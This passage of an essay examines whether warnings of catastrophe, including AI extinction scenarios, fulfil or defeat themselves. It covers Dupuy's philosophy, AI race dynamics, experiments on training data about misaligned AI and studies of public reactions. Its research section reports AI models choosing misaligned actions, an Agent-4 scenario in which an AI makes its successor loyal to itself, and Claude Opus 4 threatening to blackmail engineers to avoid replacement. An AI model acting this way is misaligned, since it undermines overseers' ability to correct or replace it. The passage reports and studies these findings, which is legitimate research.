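Dupuy, a French philosopher, is more worried about an earlier failure, in which people understand a warning and still don't believe it. His example is global warming. Scientists had publicised its consequences for 25 years, and their forecasts of warming by the end of the century still ranged from two to six degrees. Dupuy attributes half of that range to uncertainty about what people would do to cut emissions. He says it would be absurd to delay action on the grounds that we don't know how we will act.

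He takes his remedy from a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in sackcloth and ashes, which only mourners may wear. When a crowd asks who has died, he answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false".

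In the ordinary view of time, the future has many branches. A warning describes one branch, and prevention means taking another. Dupuy accepts that this is perfectly logical. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he compares it with Bison futé, the French road traffic service, which announces how bad the jams would be if drivers kept to their plans. Because the forecast is conditional, drivers who change their plans don't refute it.

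The possibility that a catastrophe won't happen weakens the motivation to prevent it. A minister who hears that there is a 10% chance of extinction can think about the remaining 90%, and nothing that happens this year will show that the world is heading for extinction. The catastrophe won't seem real to the minister until it is too late. More information won't help if the minister doesn't believe what it means. Dupuy's case is strongest for disasters like extinction, which give people no chance to learn from a first experience.

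He therefore proposes *enlightened doomsaying*, which asks people to think in what he calls *projected time*. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophical study of the proposal, sets out its structure, which comes to roughly this:

1. People choose a point in the future and treat it as fixed, in the way the past is fixed.
2. They reason as if that future would be the same whatever they did now. Oedipus could have taken a different road and would still have killed his father.
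3. They also accept that their present actions cause that future. What they expect guides what they do, and what they do brings about what they expect.
4. The loop has to close. If people's reaction to an announced future would prevent it, they can't treat that future as fixed.

This is less strange when the predicted future is a good one. Dupuy's example is France's five-year plans, which described a future economy attractive enough for people to want and believable enough for them to expect. A steelmaker who expects carmakers to expand will build a new furnace, and the extra steel helps the carmakers expand. Everyone knows the future depends on what they do, but they treat it as settled when making plans.

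An invented example shows how step 4 causes the problem with catastrophes. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and people reduce the risk by half a percentage point for each point in the official forecast. If the forecasters announce 30%, the risk drops to 15% and their forecast is wrong. If they announce 20%, the risk drops to 20% and their forecast is right. Dupuy calls a forecast that stays true after people react to it a *fixed point*. In this example, the accurate forecast leaves humanity with a higher risk (20%) than the inaccurate one does (15%).

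Suppose a warning works completely. People believe the disaster is part of the actual future, and their belief leads them to prevent it. In branching time, the disaster remains something that could have happened. In projected time, whatever never happens was impossible all along, so the people of the ark would have worked to prevent something impossible. Dupuy thinks the biblical prophet Jonah fled from his mission for a similar reason. Jonah foresaw that he would look like a false prophet when the people of Nineveh repented and God spared them.

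One simple fix is to leave the date out of the prophecy. If the catastrophe is bound to come eventually and people can only keep postponing it, the prophecy never becomes false. *Diabolical Diagramming* explains that this doesn't satisfy Dupuy because people who believe that disaster is coming whatever they do may decide to do nothing.

His own answer is that the fixed future should be one in which people only just avoid the catastrophe. The announcement has to include both the catastrophe, to frighten people, and its absence, to give them hope. He calls this combination *indeterminacy* and wants the catastrophe's weight in it to be as small as possible, or vanishingly small for something like a world nuclear war. He denies that the weight is a probability, because probabilities apply to alternatives and his single future contains both outcomes. The prophecy then comes true except for the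 tiny weight given to the catastrophe.

Dupuy uses near misses to show that an event can be both absent and present. His daughter once flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same service disappeared into the sea. He was still shaken years later, although it would hardly have troubled him if she had flown a year before the crash. During the Cold War, the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, put humanity's survival down to luck. Dupuy wonders whether the near misses protected people by keeping them from getting used to the danger.

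That is possible, but we can't tell from the Cold War. We would see the same near misses and the same survival whether fear protected everyone or McNamara was right that it was luck. Dupuy's answer also gives up much of his proposal's appeal. People were supposed to act because the catastrophe was no longer one possibility among many, but now it is a vanishingly small part of a future in which it doesn't happen. It isn't obvious why someone who wasn't moved by a 10% chance would find that more alarming.

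A more modest version seems usable. A planning group can imagine that it is ten years after a catastrophe and ask how it happened and who could have stopped it. This needs no new theory of time, but it relies on Carroll's finding that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Dupuy wants to use that effect deliberately. Because it also distorts people's estimates, the group should write down its probabilities before the exercise starts.

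### False belief and giving up

According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy requires a theory of time to be consistent and "not true, but useful". An obvious objection is that he is asking people to believe something false. He can fairly reply that when a whole group adopts the fixed future together, as the French planners did, nobody is deceived about what depends on them. But he writes that a lone prophet's method works better when the audience doesn't know about it. An AI researcher who privately put the risk of catastrophe at 10% but publicly called it inevitable would be relying on similar concealment, and people who found out would have good reason to ignore the next warning.

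Treating disasters as fixed also makes it hard to set priorities. The government in the earlier example chose the broad measure by comparing how much each option reduced the risk. It could not make that comparison if it had to treat all three scenarios as its actual future.

Certainty about a catastrophe also makes drastic measures easier to justify. Dupuy himself brings up Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for future murders before they have done anything. Someone who is sure that a particular laboratory will destroy the world could excuse almost anything done to its staff.

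Another problem is that the fixed future coordinates people only if they believe in it. *Diabolical Diagramming* points out that companies profiting from fossil fuels have little reason to adopt a view of time that would put them out of business. Seeing how powerful those companies are could discourage everyone else. The same is true of companies that profit from building AI quickly.

Certainty can also justify giving up, because work to prevent an inevitable catastrophe is wasted. On the log-odds argument, trying to prevent even a nearly certain catastrophe may look like a poor use of effort. Dupuy agrees with this objection. He attacks the French "collapsologists", among them Yves Cochet, who has written that the collapse of globalised society is certain around 2030 and that people can now alter its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks that such writers and complacent optimists both make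 catastrophe more likely, because neither gives anyone a reason to act. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who said that people who are certain war is coming help to bring it about, while those who are certain of peace drift carelessly into war.

Dupuy complains that the collapsologists credit him with an idea he calls absurd, that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they are certain it will happen. In his view, they confuse certainty, which is how sure someone is, with necessity. He calls an event necessary if, once it has happened, it seems as if it always had to happen, even though until then it might not have. The distinction is consistent, but people reading the warning in a newspaper would probably miss it.

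Dario Amodei makes a similar objection about AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says people discussing the risks should avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and more broadly for any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk.

A false belief can be self-fulfilling only if it becomes truer as it spreads. Amodei argues at some length that the belief in inevitable doom is false. As he describes it, pessimists argue that training on many tasks will teach AI systems to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks they treat a vague argument about incentives as proof. In his experience, the behaviour of trained models is very hard to predict from first principles, and models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from instead of pursuing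 one narrow goal. He still regards misalignment as a real risk. This is a reasonable case against inevitability, but it is weaker against someone who thinks doom is 60% likely. When he calls the belief self-fulfilling, he gives no argument for it. The mechanism would presumably be the one Jaspers describes, and whether people react that way is a question for psychologists.

Mowshowitz objects mainly to the label "doomerism", which he calls a slur, or at least an attack on people instead of their arguments. He also thinks Amodei's essay misdescribes what the most worried people believe. For example, they don't assume that an AI system would have a single narrow goal, because power is useful for many goals. He quotes Harlan Stewart, who complains that Amodei never says which critics he means, so nobody can check whether they hold the view he rejects.

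Mowshowitz is right that the broad definition is a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, so they aren't saying that doom is inevitable, and their claim gives people something to do. A reader who hears "doomer" will probably group them with people who have given up. Still, the belief in Amodei's narrow definition would be harmful if people held it, and Mowshowitz doesn't defend it.

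Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about how strong warnings affected politics. Amodei thinks that in 2023 and 2024 sensational commentators called for extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this provoked a backlash, so that by 2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mostly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and partly on the passage of time without a disaster. If Amodei is right, the people who gave the loudest warnings reduced the precautions they were asking for. Neither offers evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

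### Races that people expect

A government that believes a rival will race to build powerful AI may race too, and the rival may reason in the same way. In this invented example, each number is how good a government thinks the result would be for its country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 3 |

Let q be the probability the government assigns to its rival racing. Holding back is worth 10(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 7(1 − q) + 3q, so holding back is better if q is below 0.5. If both governments put q at 0.4, both hold back and do well. If a widely read story about an unavoidable race then raises both estimates to 0.6, both race, and the story appears to have been a good prediction.

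The result depends on the payoff of 7 for winning alone. If a government would rather win alone than have both sides hold back, so that the 7 becomes a 12, racing is better whatever the rival does and the story makes no difference. People who call a race unavoidable are in effect claiming that governments have this preference. Anyone who thinks extinction or loss of control is a likely result of winning should doubt that claim.

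Nobody seems to have measured how much such stories have influenced AI policy. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum post, asks readers for historical cases. One tentative suggestion is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted very capable AI within a few years and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The post also links to a February 2023 message in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, partly by interesting many people in it. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but warning that a technology could be overwhelmingly powerful can also attract people to it.

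*AI 2027* could have this effect. In its story, a committee keeps a misaligned system running while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and an official could conclude that the United States needs a bigger lead. The authors say they recommend neither ending, and they propose a verified slowdown by both countries. Verification is the right kind of remedy for the problem in the table, because each side's inspectors could lower the other side's q. But the disclaimer is easy to forget, and most of the story is about the race.

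Amodei's essay rejects the inevitability of doom, yet it describes the arrival of almost unimaginable power as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Mowshowitz reads the essay as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. If believing that doom is inevitable can help cause it, the same is true of a race. The effect is easier to see with a race because the people who believe it is inevitable include those who would be racing.

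### Stories in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of science fiction and research about hostile AI. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that models learn from this text how people expect an AI system to behave, and then behave that way. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, described the hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* and asked for experiments. He called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

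Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report what they describe as the first controlled study. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and story passages. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems misbehaving, while the other's showed them facing the same temptations and behaving well.

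The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They took one situation from *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model has to choose between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and making it loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training:

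| Text about AI in the training data | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results support the hypothesis, but they don't show that warnings in particular did the harm, because the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as alarming stories. The added stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect than those of misbehaviour, whose small effect didn't carry over to other situations. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the results of 45% and 51% may reflect these small models' poor understanding of the questions more than any hostile tendency.

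Commercial models go through *post-training*, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. After the same post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if its training text included clear examples of it. But when they added such stories only late in training, the harm lasted. They trained each kind of model only once, used far smaller models than the leading companies do, and tested the models' choices in written scenarios, not their actions.

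OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a version of this experiment on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not safety training, which might have hidden the effect. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. In tests of conversation, both copies trained on the documents did as well as the third or better, and the one trained on misbehaviour did best on one test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

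One possible explanation is that reading about misalignment of either kind makes the subject familiar, and later training can build on that. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. It used one set of documents at one stage of training, and notes that the set may have been too small. The models might also have become better at noticing that they were being tested, in which case the real improvement would be smaller than measured.

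Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model sometimes threatened to blackmail engineers in tests with fictional scenarios when it learned that they might replace it. According to Euronews (2026), the company now believes that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The research behind the claim, *Teaching Claude Why*, is more careful. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and didn't prepare Claude to act as an agent. They think the model treated the test prompts as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.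 When they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave) and on stories about admirable AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

The experiment didn't include retraining without the hostile stories, so it shows that good examples help, but not that bad ones caused the blackmail. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas also worked very well, although these contained nothing about hostile AI. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training, but OpenAI did not find this with its own documents. The difference may be because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described a whole character, or because its later training aimed at harmlessness.

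These experiments give authors little reason to stop publishing catastrophe scenarios. If hostile stories do harm, a company can outweigh them in its own training data, which worked much better than filtering in the study by Tice and colleagues. Without the scenarios, we would also lose whatever prevention they inspire. Tice and colleagues do think some filtering may be worthwhile, but their example is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, rather than stories about AI takeover. Such discussion could help a model detect when it is being watched.

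## What attention to extinction does to concern, hope and action

Catastrophe scenarios also affect the people who read them. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today, that it frightens them without getting them to act, and that it drives some believers to despair or violence. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read something for a few minutes and then answer questions. Researchers know much less about the effects on people who have thought about extinction for years.

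### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors comparing warnings of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* similarly complained that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI affects now.

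*Nature*'s charge is partly about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, asks whether each alleged effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms. For example, investment in AI grew as warnings spread, but the release of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the warnings. It accepts that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down current harms.

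Price and Connelly (2023) replied to *Nature* within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. Huw Price, a philosopher, was a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, was its director, so both had a stake in the subject. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also saw connections between current harms and later threats. If addictive software is damaging people's mental health now, for example, society will find it harder to deal with any later threat.

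Their main objection was about risk management. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price later shortened this to the slogan "big bang, low bar".

Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets warned that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected to a delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

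For AI that could kill everyone, Price and Connelly suggest a standard closer to that of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price and Connelly offer this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

This is a good argument against *Nature*'s dismissive tone. Editors who want everyone to set such a danger aside need strong evidence that it is tiny, and Price doubts that they had the expertise to judge. But the argument doesn't show how much attention the danger deserves. The aviation figure has no clear equivalent for AI, because Price and Connelly don't say whether one "flight" would be one model, one company or one year.

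Their rule also seems to clash with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who put the burden of proof on anyone who would limit people's freedom, but the two are compatible if studying a danger requires little evidence and banning something because of it requires more. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and he thinks addressing near and distant risks together would waste less of both. In their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), who also take extinction seriously, argue for discussing both kinds of harm.

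Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants in each group except the control group read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject, which was either existential risks, immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

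Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have. This is how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings, in points:

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
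| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but they did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. Even people who had just read them rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits *Nature*'s charge, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 found a small rise, and the simple average of the two results is a drop of about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. The headlines may therefore distract people slightly from present harms, but a large distraction is unlikely.

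A more serious limitation is that participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could raise one score without lowering another. Ministers, newspapers and funders are less able to do this. A regulator with ten inspectors that assigns one to study loss of control has one fewer to check hiring software for bias. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the results.

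*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Measuring that effect would require following budgets, hearings and news coverage for several years and estimating what they would have been without the warnings.

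### Fear without action

Short warnings seem to raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risk, and every story left its readers more concerned.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development goes on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But the attendees had chosen to come, and their median estimate was already 50%, so a less interested audience might react differently. There was also no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from that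 of the occasion.

Concern doesn't always lead to action, and research on *fear appeals*, much of it about health, offers one explanation. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to change what people do. In an influential model by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is. If it seems serious, they ask whether there is an effective remedy they could carry out. Those who believe there is try to control the danger, while the others try to control their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

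Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, disagree about how much it matters whether a fear appeal tells people what they can do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size puts about 61% of the people who get the message above the average of those who don't. Messages with advice on what to do worked better, but those without it still had some effect, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired.

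In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had used stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and measured what people actually did. Six experiments qualified. In those, a more threatening message changed behaviour only if people also had a remedy they found credible.

A smoker who reads a frightening warning can stop smoking, but someone who reads about extinction by AI cannot remove the danger alone. That reader has to believe that a law or treaty would work and that governments might adopt it. The lesson that warnings work better when people believe in a remedy probably carries over to AI, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size.

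A survey experiment in Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation supports that lesson. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. One was frightening, one was hopeful and stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk the highest score out of seven, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article.

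All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one increased it at least as much as the frightening one. If the hopeful article did better, it seems to have been partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Roniger wrote the articles herself and used only one of each kind, so differences other than emotional tone might explain some of the results. She measured attitudes and intentions, such as whether people planned to read more about AI risk, but not what they later did.

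Existential risk ranked last overall among six themes in a message test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested three messages on each theme: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, 15 times over. Jobs ranked first overall, although existential risk rose to fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

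This method produces only a ranking. A message can come last and still make people more likely to act than if they had read nothing. The test also measured which messages people preferred, and didn't require anyone to sign a petition or take any other action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about the threat to jobs but rarely connected it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

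Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University found that warnings about jobs don't necessarily win support for policies either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups each read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no date. Taken together, the three versions made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology. They did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

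In Menon and Zhang's study, only the version with a 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because they found it more believable than the versions with nearer dates. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), earlier research also found that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it. Menon and Zhang's results concern job loss, so they are only indirect evidence about extinction, but they are a reason to doubt that an author can win support for precautions just by bringing forward the date of a catastrophe.

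Climate research provides better evidence about behaviour. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published an experiment that compared eleven short ways of encouraging concern about the climate, using 59,440 people in 63 countries. Arousing negative emotions by describing the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other method. The best methods for strengthening belief in climate change and support for climate policy increased them by only 2% to 3%. To measure effort, the researchers offered a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the methods got people to do more of it, and several got them to do less.

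Many people have argued about the climate for decades, so their opinions on it may be harder to change than opinions about AI. Doing a dull task on a computer also takes a different kind of effort from calling a politician. But people may share a frightening message without doing anything more demanding, and that probably applies to AI too. Coxon's post got over 110 million views, which shows that it spread very widely but not how many viewers acted on it.

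In the most recent of these tests, in July and August 2026, the research company Engagious had focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women use dials to show their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the company replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the group no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

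Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the name of a client. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the break-in may not explain the whole difference. The company recorded reactions and opinions, not behaviour. In the first round, participants supported six different safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is still useful for people who want robust measures. Campaigners might not have to convince people that extinction is likely before asking them to support a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

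### People who look away

Warnings could also fail because people avoid thinking about death and so dismiss a real danger. Trippenbach and colleagues take this idea from *terror management theory*, according to which reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. A message that everyone will die might therefore get people's attention and then lose it. Trippenbach and colleagues add that most people underestimate exponential growth, which makes a story like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, and that nobody has personal experience of anything comparable to an AI takeover.

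They say they are only inferring that these theories apply to AI. A large replication project, Many Labs 4, also failed to reproduce one of terror management theory's classic results. People may also dismiss extinction simply because they don't find it plausible. The Engagious focus groups are slight evidence for this. If participants had rejected the first script to avoid thinking about death, they should have resisted the second at least as strongly, because it made the threat more believable. Instead they became more receptive.

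*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is another reason to think people can face the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that raised public concern. They say it succeeded because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, people can engage with the possibility of mass death when they have something familiar to compare it with.

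The Hugging Face break-in may now provide part of such a comparison for AI. If disbelief keeps people from acting, evidence that an early step has already happened may work better than Dupuy's remedy of treating the catastrophe as fixed. But proof of one step can make the whole scenario seem more likely than it is, so communicators should use it carefully.

Trippenbach and colleagues would rather campaign first on jobs and children. They hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They admit such a campaign might stop at something shallow, such as age limits for chatbots. Those limits would do nothing about loss of control. So someone would eventually have to explain the larger danger to the officials who write the rules, even if the public never hears much about it.

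### Years of expecting the worst

Reading five headlines is very different from believing for years that humanity will probably die. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Because he posted it on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how seriously to take it, and he played on that doubt at the end of the post.

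Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so by his measure someone who thinks the situation is almost hopeless can still achieve something. The measure could help such a person keep working, but it would be a poor way to divide a budget, because the same gain in log-odds adds far less to the chance of survival at 1% than at 50%.

Yudkowsky wasn't telling people to give up, although his slogan about dying can be read that way. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked in computer security, replied a few days later and proposed "play to your outs" instead. In a card game, an *out* is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should identify those cards and play as if one of them is coming, while knowing that it probably isn't. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can likewise ask how people might still survive and what would help most in those cases.

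The two slogans would often lead to the same work. Ladish's has the advantage of directing attention to ways of surviving, much as Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories do. Its risk is that someone who plans around one lucky event may forget how unlikely it is. An experiment could test which slogan makes people work better or suffer less, but nobody seems to have run one.

There is also very little systematic evidence on distress among people who work on AI risk. Some have written about their anxiety and exhaustion, but they may not be typical, and anxious people may be more likely to enter the field. A useful study would begin before people took these jobs, compare them with people in similarly demanding work, and keep following those who quit.

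The closest large survey is about climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. The researchers questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether long preoccupation had caused the distress. Young people can also already see some effects of climate change, while extinction by AI remains a prediction. Still, the survey makes it plausible that worry about a global danger could harm many people in ways a five-minute experiment would not detect.

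Violence is the most serious of the alleged effects. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn the building down.

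Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that the accused man faced charges of attempted murder and arson. The authorities allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Sam Altman and was carrying a document about his opposition to AI. Two years earlier he had been active in an online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that at a court appearance in July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health.

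The allegations connect the attack with fear of AI but don't show what caused it. Fox LA noted that it was unclear which events or material, if any, had moved the accused man from online discussion to violence. Warnings of extinction may have contributed, and so may his mental health or something in his life that the public doesn't know about. Many people have read the same warnings without hurting anyone.

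Experiments that test messages can't establish how much warnings raise the risk of violence, because they measure average effects. Suppose a warning leads one reader in 20 million to attack someone. An experiment with 10,800 participants would have less than a 0.1% chance of including such a reader, and the averages would look normal. If 100 million people read the warning, we would still expect five attacks.

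A danger this small per reader doesn't justify suppressing a warning that may be true, because a catastrophe could kill far more people. But it is a reason to phrase the warning as a conditional claim, which gives readers something lawful to work for, such as a slowdown. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to moderate their rhetoric and tactics. Even if extinction is the likely outcome, killing one company's chief executive would leave its rivals free to continue and discredit the people asking every company to slow down.
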